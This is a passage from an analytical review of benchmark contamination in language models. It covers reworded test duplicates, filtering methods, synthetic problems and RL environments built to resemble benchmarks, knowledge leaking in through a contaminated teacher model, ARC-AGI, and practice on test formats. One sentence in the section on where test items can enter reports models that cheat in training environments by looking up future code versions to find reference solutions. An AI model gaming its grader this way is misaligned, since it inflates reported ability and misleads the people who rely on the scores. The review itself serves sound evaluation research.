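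It is also unclear whether the gains depended on training on duplicates of test items. For the unseen half, the duplicates were simply other mysteries from the same generator. The researchers also trained on the texts in Olmo's corpus whose embeddings were closest to MuSR's. This barely changed the score, so they concluded that duplication drives the gains and similarity of topic does not. But their search had found nothing resembling a MuSR problem in the corpus, and the highest cosine similarity was only about 0.4. Training on new mysteries from the same generator would be a better comparison. If the unseen items improved just as much, the gain would come from practising the benchmark's kind of problem, whether or not the training set also contained duplicates of test items.

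The ZebraLogic results give the least support to the idea that training on reworded items raises scores across a benchmark. Training on reworded puzzles hardly helped, and training on puzzles with all three changes combined made the model worse. The researchers tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles, and the teacher's reasoning about them, too different from the real test. The figures are also hard to interpret because Olmo had already been exposed to the puzzles, including many on the "unseen" side. The control, ARC-Challenge, consists of science questions, so its flat score is weak evidence about logical reasoning.

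Training on exact copies of MBPP exercises produced a large gap between seen and unseen exercises, the usual sign of memorisation. After training on reworded copies, the gap was small, but accuracy on the control, a set of Python exercises called HumanEval, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. This rise could reflect real transfer, since the reworded set included alternative solutions, checked against the tests, with a comment above each line of code, similar to ordinary teaching material. It could also reflect overlap between the two collections of short Python exercises, so that a duplicate of an MBPP item may nearly duplicate a HumanEval item as well. The figures are also noisy, with standard errors of three to four points each. If we treat the tests as independent, the 7.2-point gain on unseen exercises is only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference.

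### Four duplicates in ten thousand

In those experiments the model trained on little besides duplicates, so a second set of runs mixed them with other data. About 40% of the candidates sampled for an MBPP item were duplicates, and these candidates came from the closest 0.1% of the training text. Multiplying the two gives 0.04%, or four duplicates of each item in every 10,000 training examples. Spiesberger and colleagues applied that rate to MuSR by fine-tuning three base models for ten passes on 10,000 examples from Olmo's data. They replaced 500 of the examples with four reworded copies of each of 125 mysteries in one condition and with four exact copies of each in another, and left the data unchanged in a third. Final accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

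| Model | Half of MuSR | No copies | Reworded copies | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on reworded copies raised scores on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each difference was statistically significant. The evidence is weaker for the Olmo model because the reworded copies had made no difference on unseen items halfway through training, and about half of the later gap came from the uncontaminated model's score falling.

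The memorisation gap, which is the gain on seen items minus the gain on unseen items, again depends on the kind of copy. With exact copies, it was 23 points for Olmo, 32 for Qwen3 and 26 for Qwen3.5. With reworded copies, it was only 3 to 6 points. An evaluator who compares seen items with unseen ones would notice exact copies at once but could easily miss reworded ones, even though the reworded copies had raised the score on the whole benchmark.

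The rate of duplicates in these runs may not be realistic. The figure of four in 10,000 per test item comes from MBPP, whose items are common beginner's exercises, while Olmo's data contained no duplicates of MuSR. Since all 125 mysteries had copies, MuSR material made up 5% of the training set. Even for MBPP the rate looks high. If each of its 257 test items had its own duplicates at that rate, they would make up about 10% of all the training data, which is hard to believe unless many examples duplicate several items at once. The runs are good evidence that a few hundred reworded items late in training can inflate a score, but weak evidence of how inflated published scores are. The error could go either way, since many developers now use far more machine-rewritten text than Olmo's did.

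### How developers filter now

Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed published filtering procedures. Every filter with a stated method compared strings using n-grams, with n between 10 (DeepSeek-R1) and 20 (Claude Opus 4.5). The Gemini 2.5 report mentioned semantic filtering but gave no details.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a more careful version of string matching, which the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi uses for its six open models. The filter indexes runs of eight tokens. When it finds one in a training document, it extends the match token by token and then scores the overlap, giving more weight to rare runs and requiring a closer match for short items. It removes documents that score 0.85 or more. If each word were one token, the ferry problem with two words changed would still share four runs of eight tokens with the original, so the filter would at least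 examine it.

The K2 Team had removed 88,625 documents by the time of the report. Most of the matches were near-exact copies, and 84.6% involved the general-knowledge tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The team acknowledges that the filter will not find paraphrased or translated items. This is a serious gap because the corpus has about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and a model that rewrites a web page containing a test item may unintentionally reword the item too. Developers can catch such items more easily before the rewriting, but about three quarters of the text that the K2 Team kept from one family of public web datasets was already synthetic when the team obtained it.

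The same problem occurs in translation, so *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which translated training text into 36 languages, filtered the English documents first. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) improved the normalisation step for its theorem-proving model. Its filter strips out comments and proofs and replaces each theorem's name before comparing the statements, so a renamed theorem still matches. The developers leave approximate matches to manual review.

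Searching by meaning can produce many false matches. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues at Cisco, 2025) compared methods on data for a computer-security model. Exact and n-gram matching found no copies of the CyberMetric-500 benchmark in Alpaca, a widely used set of training instructions. Embedding similarity alone flagged 33.2% of the benchmark's items, but only 2.2% remained after a language model checked the matches. Texts about security share so much vocabulary that their embeddings are close even when the questions differ.

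The Cisco researchers also tested a dataset whose makers had openly built it from CTIBench, another security benchmark. In one part of CTIBench, exact matching found 83.1% of the items, but the embedding search with a language-model check confirmed only 74.9%. A semantic filter can therefore miss even verbatim copies, so developers need to run it alongside string matching.

Spiesberger and colleagues propose a small, open model that would judge whether two texts are duplicates, and have trained two prototypes. The one for MBPP found 89% of the duplicates in its validation set and wrongly flagged 3 of the 420 other pairs. But duplicates made up a quarter of that set. If only four in 10,000 pairs were duplicates, the same error rates would produce three or four correct detections and about 70 false alarms, so developers would still need an embedding search first to narrow down the pairs.

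### Where a rewording ends and a new problem begins

The number of duplicates a search finds depends on what counts as a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 of their confirmed pairs into seven types, from closest to most distant. The table's examples are illustrative, and its figures are percentages of pairs.

| Type of duplicate | Example | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
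| Nearly verbatim | The ferry problem with a few small edits | 15.3 | 2.2 |
| Reworded in the same language | "Tuesday's timetable had six sailings, but two never left…" | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| Another programming language | The volume of a sphere in C instead of Python | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| Another human language | The ferry problem in Portuguese | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Logical complement | Keep the odd numbers in a list, where the test asks for the even ones | 1.6 | 4.1 |
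| More general problem | Sort a list of any length, where the test has a list of five | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| Same algorithm, different problem | A baker fills 6 trays with 45 rolls each and drops 2 trays; how many rolls are left? | 63.2 | 42.9 |

Only the first four types are rewordings or translations in the ordinary sense, and they account for 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. Most of the rest are different problems that the same method solves. The headline figures would be lower if they counted only the first four types, though we can't tell by how much, because a test item may have duplicates of several types.

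*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) uses a stricter test to select paraphrases for an experiment on detecting contamination. It accepts a paraphrase only if the answer is unchanged, the two versions have at most 60% of their distinct words in common, and two language models agree that each version implies the other. Of 200 questions, 138 produced an acceptable paraphrase. Both altered versions of the ferry problem fail this test, although anyone who can solve either one can solve the original. The version with two words changed fails because 86% of the distinct words are the same. The timetable version shares few words with the original, but it describes only Tuesday, so it doesn't imply that the ferry makes six crossings on other days.

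The functional definition handles those cases better, but it makes duplication depend on the learner. In the competitive-programming experiment by Zhang and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning on a problem did not improve accuracy on the same problem retold with a new story, while reinforcement learning raised it by 14 points. Read literally, the definition would make the retold problem a duplicate under reinforcement learning but not under supervised fine-tuning. A more capable model can also recognise a familiar method in more forms, so the same corpus would contain more duplicates for it.

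The judges in the Olmo search applied a looser rule than the definition. In the final check, they assessed whether the training problem gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem, even if it wasn't enough to solve it. In one pair, the MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the training task is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The same short algorithm solves both, once the programmer thinks of counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. That substitution is arguably the only hard part of the test item, and the training example doesn't contain it.

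A workable boundary between contamination and legitimate training has to depend on what the test item is meant to measure. MBPP is meant to show that a model can write routine Python functions. A model that learned to filter even numbers from a list by practising that exact task does have that ability, and any corpus that teaches programming will contain such tasks. Developers may also argue that training on every common task is how to build a useful model. Finding duplicates of every MBPP item is therefore weak evidence that the score is misleading about routine exercises, though it would undermine a claim that the model can work out unfamiliar ones. In a CodeForces contest, finding the method is usually most of the difficulty, and a training problem that teaches the same method with a different story can remove that difficulty even if it shares no sentences with the test.

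## Training on synthetic problems and RL environments modelled on a benchmark

A developer can prepare a model for a benchmark without using any of its items, by making thousands of new problems with the same format, topics and grading. The chalk problem in the first section is an example. Even a perfect filter for copies of benchmark items would not remove these problems, so finding no copies in the training text isn't enough to establish what the score means.

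### How developers make the data

One method is to vary a seed item. The answer to the ferry problem is (crossings − cancellations) × passengers, so a short program can pick new numbers and work out each answer. With 4 to 12 crossings, 20 to 99 passengers and 1 to 3 cancellations, it can produce 9 × 80 × 3 = 2,160 problems, including the original. A team that draws 1,000 of these at random, with repeats allowed, has a 37% chance of drawing the original.

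A language model can vary a problem's story and method as well as its numbers. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a training loop that would suit any benchmark with checkable answers. A model writes new tasks like the benchmark's and attempts them, a program checks the results, and the model trains on the reasoning behind its correct solutions. The improved model then repeats the process. The foundation, a non-profit that builds reasoning benchmarks, thinks this can scale to millions of tasks.

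Developers can use the history of software projects to build training tasks modelled on coding benchmarks. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and RL-environment start-ups for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe tasks with the same structure as SWE-bench Verified items, each built from a version of a project in which some tests fail. A team can create training tasks in the benchmark's format by applying the same method to fixes that are not in the benchmark.

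Developers build imitations of real applications for tests of computer use. Barber and Denain's examples include copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal. In the Excel copy, a model might have to build a pivot table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks.

### Where test items can enter

If some seeds come from the benchmark's test split, the program or model that varies them will produce reworded test items. A developer who builds environments from software projects may pick a repair that the benchmark also uses, or leave the project's later history in the environment. One interviewee mentioned models that cheat by looking up future versions of the code, which could contain the benchmark's reference solutions.

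The model that writes the problems can also introduce contamination. Gemini 3 Flash could reconstruct a SWE-bench repair from its identifier, and a model that has memorized a famous benchmark in this way may reproduce one of its problems when asked to write new ones in the same style. A team can also target a benchmark deliberately without contamination, for example by generating ten batches of synthetic problems and keeping the one that raises the benchmark score most.

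The hardest route to detect runs through a teacher, a model whose outputs another model learns to imitate. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, trained a teacher on the test items of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They then trained a student on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, without showing it GPQA. The student minimised

L = (1 − α) L_hard + α L_soft

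where L_hard measures its distance from the correct answers to the medical questions, L_soft measures its distance from the teacher's numerical outputs for each option, and α sets the balance between them.

The student was a two-layer version of BERT, a small language model from 2018. After ordinary training it scored 25.8% on GPQA, about what guessing would give. After learning from the contaminated teacher it scored 73.9%, close to the 77.3% reported for OpenAI's o1. With α at only 0.1, it still scored 48.5%. When the researchers ran the experiment with RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the student reached 69.2%. They found that RACE had much less in common with GPQA than the medical questions did, so overlap can't explain most of the gain.

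A search of the student's training questions would find nothing wrong, because the knowledge came from the teacher's outputs. But the experiment was an extreme case, because the teacher could answer 95% of the test and the student saw the teacher's exact numerical outputs, which carry much more information than the written answers that developers often use as synthetic data. The effect also looks smaller in newer models. Llama students with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters reached 35.9% and 39.4%, though the main results include no uncontaminated score for either. Mansurov and colleagues have shown that this kind of leakage is possible, and that a laboratory could cause it unknowingly by using a teacher whose training data it hasn't seen, but how much it adds to commercial models' scores is unknown.

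### Buying environments

Laboratories build some environments and buy others. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. A replica of a simple website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put the cost of a good replica of a product like Slack at about $300,000.

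A buyer can use an environment to train a model by reinforcement learning (RL), to measure a model, or to collect successful attempts for another model to imitate. All three uses need a task and a grader, so the same product works for each. An employee of one start-up estimated that requests for RL outnumber requests for benchmarking by 10 or 20 to one. Sellers often can't tell how a customer has used their environments.

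Whether an environment is a fair test therefore depends on which models have trained on it. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, so laboratories have a reason to share. If a seller supplies the same tasks to two laboratories, one may keep them as a private test while the other trains on them. Comparing their models on those tasks would then be unfair, even though neither laboratory had done anything improper.

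An RL environment can resemble a benchmark without anyone intending it to. Laboratories want training tasks that the model sometimes solves, because it learns nothing from a task that it always solves or always fails. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%. A useful benchmark also needs tasks that some models pass and others fail, so environment and benchmark designers make similar choices. They may also base their tasks on the same jobs. Demand is growing for environments based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and an agent benchmark might test the same tasks because employers pay people to do them.

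Prime Intellect, which pays contributors to build RL environments, has offered bounties for ones based on prominent benchmarks. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments were moving away from the SWE-bench format and towards the tools that engineers use together, including issue trackers and code editors. This shift would make the training less specific to one benchmark.

### The Oracle Performance Gap

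Many benchmarks come with a training split, which gives researchers a natural supply of benchmark-shaped data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, compared training on that split with training on the test itself. Their measure, the Oracle Performance Gap, is

OPG = (P_test − P_train) / P_test

where P_test is the test accuracy of a model trained on the test split (the "oracle") and P_train is the test accuracy of one trained on the training split. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. DeepScaler is another collection of mathematics problems, and HeadQA consists of healthcare questions. All figures are percentages.

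| Benchmark | Parameters | Before training | Trained on training split | Trained on test split | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3 billion | 62.20 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.00 |
| MATH | 7 billion | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | 3 billion | 83.02 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07 |
| GSM8K | 7 billion | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16 |
| DeepScaler | 3 billion | 33.38 | 35.22 | 34.95 | −0.77 |
| DeepScaler | 7 billion | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66 |
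| HeadQA | 3 billion | 54.96 | 67.24 | 67.57 | 0.49 |
| HeadQA | 7 billion | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53 |

Training on the test items gave almost no advantage over training on other items from the same source. Chen and colleagues conclude that performance on unseen test items is no longer a good measure of how well these models generalize.

The gap alone is not enough to support that conclusion. If reinforcement learning had taught a model mathematics that works on any problem, training on either split would help equally and the gap would be zero. The gap would also be zero if the model had learned only habits peculiar to GSM8K, because both splits share those peculiarities. Like the subtraction of unseen from seen items in the first section, the gap measures only memorisation. Separating general skill from benchmark-specific gain requires a control benchmark.

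A small gap doesn't show that training on test items is harmless either. After up to five passes through the MATH test, the larger oracle still got 26% of the problems wrong. In this kind of training, the model never reads the answer. It makes five attempts at a problem and learns from them only if some score better than others. Models memorise far more in supervised training on exact copies. Qwen3-8B, for example, reached 99% on the half of MuSR that was copied into its training data.

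Chen and colleagues found larger gaps with supervised training than with RL, from about 5% on GSM8K to 36% on DeepScaler. The two sets of gaps are hard to compare because supervised training damaged the models. In seven of the eight cases, even the model trained on the test split did no better than the untrained one. On HeadQA the two sets of scores are identical to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error in one of the tables.

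Qwen2.5 had probably memorised part of MATH before the experiment, so the model trained on the training split may have already seen some of the test questions. The researchers reject this explanation because training raised scores above the starting level. But Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also make memorised answers easier to retrieve. Better evidence is that Chen and colleagues also report small gaps for Llama-3-8B and for questions in medicine and logic.

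### Stress tests of the trained models

Besides measuring the gap, Chen and colleagues ran three tests that assess generalization more directly. In the first, they divided MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each. The results showed that an average score can hide a failure to generalize to harder problems. The models had nearly identical averages across all levels, but those trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones, while those trained on hard problems did well on easy ones.

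The second test measured how the effect of training varied with distance from the training data. The researchers pooled 44,785 problems, trained the models on 2,000 with similar embeddings, and sorted the rest into five groups by their distance from that cluster. Training raised the larger model's accuracy by 7.25 points on the nearest group and lowered it by 2.5 points on the farthest. The smaller model gained 2.25 points on the nearest group and lost 3.75 on the farthest. Each group had only 80 problems, so the losses amount to two or three problems and could easily be noise. The effect's steady decline across the five groups in both models is more convincing.

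For the third test, the researchers changed a rule of mathematics, such as the order of operations, and told the model to use the new rule. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller. In one transcript they examined, the model ignored the new rule and applied the familiar one. The drop shows a weakness in the trained models, but the main comparison leaves out the untrained ones, so we can't say that training caused it. An unfamiliar rule may also simply be harder to follow.

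### Choosing pretraining text to match a benchmark

Developers can also use benchmarks to select ordinary web pages for pretraining instead of creating problems, as researchers at Apple did in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They embedded the benchmarks' training examples and 10 million documents, ranked the documents by their similarity to each example, and gave each document its best rank. They then trained a simple classifier to predict which documents would rank in the top 10%, so that they could apply the method to the whole collection. Even the highest-ranked pages were only moderately similar to their closest example, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

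The team targeted a set of ten standard benchmarks, called Core, and separately a different set of 39, called Noncore. It compared the results with those from DCLM-Baseline, an existing filter for good web text. The table gives average scores for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from the same web collection.

| Method of choosing text | Core (10 tests) | Noncore (39 tests) |
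|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Targeting Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Targeting Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Targeting Core raised scores on the chosen tests by 1.7 points and lowered scores on the others by 2.1. A reader who saw only the Core scores would wrongly conclude that the model had improved in general. Neither change depended on leaked items. In a smaller experiment, selecting text to match the benchmarks' test splits gave 62.4%, and matching their training splits gave 62.3%.

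Targeting a single benchmark made the trade-off much worse. When the team chose text to match HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, the model got the experiment's highest HellaSwag score, 61.5%. But it scored only 28.7% on MMLU, a four-option test of knowledge, which is near chance. Targeting MMLU gave an MMLU score of 53.0%.

Benchmarks influenced DCLM-Baseline too, because its makers chose their examples of good text by trying candidates and checking the resulting scores. The Apple researchers argue that most selection methods target benchmarks indirectly in this way, and that theirs only makes the targeting explicit. If they're right, the gradual fitting to popular benchmarks that Bean and colleagues describe also affects the choice of training text.

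### ARC-AGI and its published training set

The makers of ARC-AGI supplied the practice material themselves. François Chollet published the first version of the benchmark in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule. The 400 public training tasks show the format and teach basic ideas such as objects and counting, while official scores come from tasks that ARC Prize does not publish.

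In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 of these unpublished tasks, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 tasks, and that ARC Prize had not yet tested a version trained without those tasks.

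Training on those tasks was not contamination, since they were not test items and ARC Prize had published them for training. The score is evidence that o3 could solve new ARC puzzles after practising on others. It is weaker evidence that o3 could adapt to an unfamiliar kind of problem, because o3 had trained on the same kind of puzzle, even if each rule was new. We also can't tell from the score how much of o3's lead over models without such practice came from the 300 tasks.

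The version of o3 released publicly in April 2025 scored lower on ARC-AGI than the earlier version, but the drop doesn't show how much the earlier version had gained from training on the benchmark. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that the released version scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, and that OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC-AGI. But the released version was also a different model, used less computing at test time, and had been tuned for chat and for handling images. Any of these changes could account for some of the drop. ARC Prize also thought that the released model had probably been exposed to the public tasks indirectly.

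By the end of 2025, ARC Prize had tested Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that gave the grids as arrays of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", matching ARC's colour scheme. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ARC Prize 2025* that ARC data is well represented in the model. They assert that leading models now overfit both ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, but they can't determine whether this is accidental or how much it helps.

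The colours are strong evidence that the model knew the format, but poor evidence that Google trained it on masses of synthetic ARC puzzles, because the public tasks had been online for six years and the model could have learned the colour scheme from ordinary web text. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a model which has practised on enough generated puzzles will already have seen something close to most of the private ones, and will have little left to work out during the test. That could happen, but the Gemini transcript doesn't show that it did.

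Entrants to ARC Prize's own contest openly made synthetic puzzles. NVIDIA's NVARC team won in 2025 with 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using a model with only 4 billion parameters that trained on synthetic data and, during the test, on each task's examples. There is no reason to object to this, because the contest rewards solving ARC puzzles, which is what the team claimed to have done. The score would be misleading as a measure of the model's general intelligence.

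ARC Prize changed the format for its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover both the goal and the rules. ARC Prize now wants private test sets to differ in kind from any public examples. When it released the benchmark in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%, although later models have done far better. The low early scores don't prove that earlier ARC results did not reflect real ability, because the games also test exploration and penalise wasted moves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives a more specific clue. It found that the two models repeatedly mistook new games for known ones such as Tetris and Sokoban.

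### The breadth of the practice and the source of the next test

Whether training modelled on a benchmark spoils the score depends partly on how much more the training covers than the test does. A model that has practised all 2,160 ferry problems can answer any of them but may still fail the chalk problem. If it has also practised percentages, areas, invoices and timetables in many formats, the benchmark's items are a small part of what it has learned to do, and a high score is better evidence of arithmetic skill.

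The Apple experiments give some support to this. As the researchers targeted more Noncore benchmarks, average accuracy on the Core tests stayed flat up to about five benchmarks and then rose steadily. But variety alone does not guarantee broader gains, because targeting the ten Core benchmarks lowered scores elsewhere even though those benchmarks cover general knowledge, common sense and language.

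A developer can't establish breadth by counting its synthetic tasks, because a million tasks from one generator may all share the same patterns. Holding some of them back as a test doesn't help much, for the same reason that the Oracle Performance Gap can't detect benchmark-specific gain. Evidence of breadth has to come from gains on tasks that someone else built, with different software and a different grader. Suppose an agent trains on one company's copy of Excel and improves by 20 points on new tasks in that copy. If it also improves substantially in real Excel and in another company's copy, it has learned to use spreadsheets, and it hardly matters whether the training tasks looked like a benchmark. If it improves only in the first copy, the score supports a claim about that copy alone. The other company's tasks are a fair check only if the developer hasn't also bought them for training.

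## Practising the test's task and format

Developers can also prepare a model for a benchmark by training it on the same kind of task. They may mix questions and answers into the pretraining text, or rewrite ordinary documents as quizzes, so that the model is used to answering questions before testing. Researchers disagree about whether this is contamination.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), which compared 30 models under the same conditions, used "contamination" broadly. It counted a model as contaminated if it had been exposed to a test's items or to other data from the same distribution, even if the developer had trained on that data deliberately. By that definition, a model trained on GSM8K's training split is contaminated, even though the split is meant for training.

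Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that practising a test's task and format is not malpractice. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, since nobody can reliably detect or forbid it. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up. But they also argue that unequal practice confounds comparisons between models, since one may beat another only because it has practised more.

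Both groups therefore want to put models on an equal footing before comparing them. Liang and colleagues gave every model the same few worked examples in its prompt. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think this is too weak to make up for hundreds of thousands of training examples, so they give every model the extra training instead. The broad definition is also less useful in practice, because it covers the many recent models that have deliberately trained on questions and answers and no longer distinguishes those that have seen the test.

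### Older and newer models at the same compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which had been pretrained but not separately fine-tuned. The models had 70 million to 70 billion parameters and dated from March 2021 to mid-2024. The researchers split them into models from before and after November 2023 because technical reports began to mention practice for test tasks around then. For example, the developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 added instruction data to pretraining, while those of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures by checking the effect on benchmark scores.

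Newer models may also have used more computing power, so the researchers estimated each model's pretraining compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy and C its pretraining compute.
- r is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU's four-option questions and about zero on GSM8K.
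- cₑ is the point on the log-compute scale at which models begin to do better than guessing. Below it, the max term is zero.
- α is the rate at which accuracy rises with log compute beyond that point.
- N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
- ε is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.

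(Here θ and N don't have the meanings they had in the formula for test scores in the first section.)

The newer models led by an estimated 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, with three passes through it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. Even the mathematics data totalled only 600 million tokens over the three passes, or 0.03% of the 2 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 2.

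After this training, the difference between newer and older models was about half a point on each benchmark, and on MMLU it slightly favoured the older ones. Many older models had started at the level of guessing and gained ten points or more, while most newer models improved only a little. The difference on MMLU was still only half a point when the researchers picked the best learning rate for each newer model and left the older models' rates unchanged, so the result did not depend on settings that suited older models.

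The researchers found a similar pattern when they grouped the models by training language instead of date. Models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by about 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and equal fine-tuning removed most of that lead too. The two groupings overlap a good deal, so this isn't fully independent evidence.

### Recreating the gap

If practice explains the newer models' lead, older models should gain the same lead when they practise. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained a copy of each of the larger models from before November 2023 for one pass through the same data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. Further training of both the copies and the originals reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

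The researchers also trained a classifier to predict whether a model was old or new from its compute and score. It was right 65% of the time for MMLU and 74% for GSM8K. When the older models had practised, its accuracy fell to about 52%, barely better than chance.

This experiment shows that practice can produce a gap of the right size, and that the adjustment can remove a gap known to come from practice. The original gap may still have had another cause. For example, better pretraining data might have made the newer models better at mathematics and led to much the same scores.

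### The same questions in two formats

The second experiment changed the test instead of the models. Evaluators commonly put multiple-choice questions to language models in two ways. For the ferry problem, a lettered version would list four options, say A) 90, B) 180, C) 225 and D) 270, and ask the model to pick one. In a "cloze" version, the prompt contains only the question. The evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation and takes the most probable one as its choice. Both versions use the same question and candidate answers, but only the lettered one requires the model to match an answer to a letter.

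MMLU normally uses lettered options, while ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use the cloze format. Newer models had no significant lead on ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag in that format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote those two benchmarks with lettered options and put MMLU in the cloze format. The table gives the difference between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points. The last column gives the difference after all the models had trained on the multiple-choice data.

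| Benchmark | Cloze | Lettered options | Lettered options, after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

None of the differences in the cloze column or the last column is statistically significant. If newer models had memorised the answers to ARC-Challenge questions, they should have done better on the cloze version too, because a memorised answer would be a highly probable continuation. They did better only when they had to choose a letter, which suggests that they had learned to handle lettered questions in general.

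Leaked questions could still explain part of MMLU's lettered result. If a web page gives a question with its four options and the correct letter, a model could memorise the letter without learning to produce the answer in words. This is less plausible for HellaSwag, because the researchers created the lettered version themselves.

Choosing the right letter is a separate ability from knowing the answer, and small models in particular tend to favour option A whatever the question. A model that always answers A will score about 25% on a four-option test however much it knows. The format can also inflate scores. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) summarises research in which models exploited clues in the set of options, or succeeded by picking the least wrong answer without identifying the right one. Practice with lettered questions could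 therefore help a model show what it knows, teach it to exploit the format, or do both.

The format experiment has no counterpart for GSM8K, where the newer models' lead was more than twice as large. Hugging Face, which ran a public leaderboard that included both tests, reported that some instruction-tuning data contained GSM8K questions. Contamination could therefore explain more of the lead on GSM8K than on MMLU.

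### What else the extra training teaches

A model that works through 600,000 mathematics problems three times may learn some mathematics as well as the format. Suppose an older model scores 30% on GSM8K and a newer one 49%, and both score 60% after this training. The equal scores could mean that the older model was already as good at mathematics as the newer one and only needed to get used to the task, or that it was worse at mathematics and caught up during the training.

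Equal scores after the same training are therefore evidence that models have equal potential, but not that they were equally skilled beforehand. For MMLU, the cloze results suggest that older models already knew about as much as newer ones. There is more reason to suspect a real difference in skill on GSM8K, because each prompt contained five example questions with answers, so a model didn't need prior practice to see what form the answer should take. The 19 points matter to a school that wants to use a model as it stands, wherever they came from, while the scores after training matter more to a company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own mathematics problems.

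The lack of a significant difference on GSM8K also doesn't rule out a fairly large one. In a separate causal analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate the newer models' remaining lead at 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, which is compatible with a lead of up to about six points. On MMLU, the estimate is −0.4 with a standard error of 0.9, so a large remaining lead is unlikely.

That analysis also assumes that fine-tuning after pretraining has the same sort of effect as practice during pretraining. It assumes, too, that practice has a saturation point and that the extra training took every model to it. If it hadn't, the newer models would keep a head start. The researchers point out that older models did catch up, which suggests saturation, but only if we already assume that the newer models had no other advantage.

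Results on harder benchmarks were mixed. Newer models led on GPQA and MuSR by about 1.5 points each, and equal training removed nearly all of that lead. Hugging Face had chosen these two tests partly because it believed models had not yet been trained on their questions, so the lead probably didn't come from contamination. After equal training, newer models still had a significant lead on MMLU-Pro (2.4 points, down from 3.6) and on the hardest MATH problems (1.3, down from 1.6).

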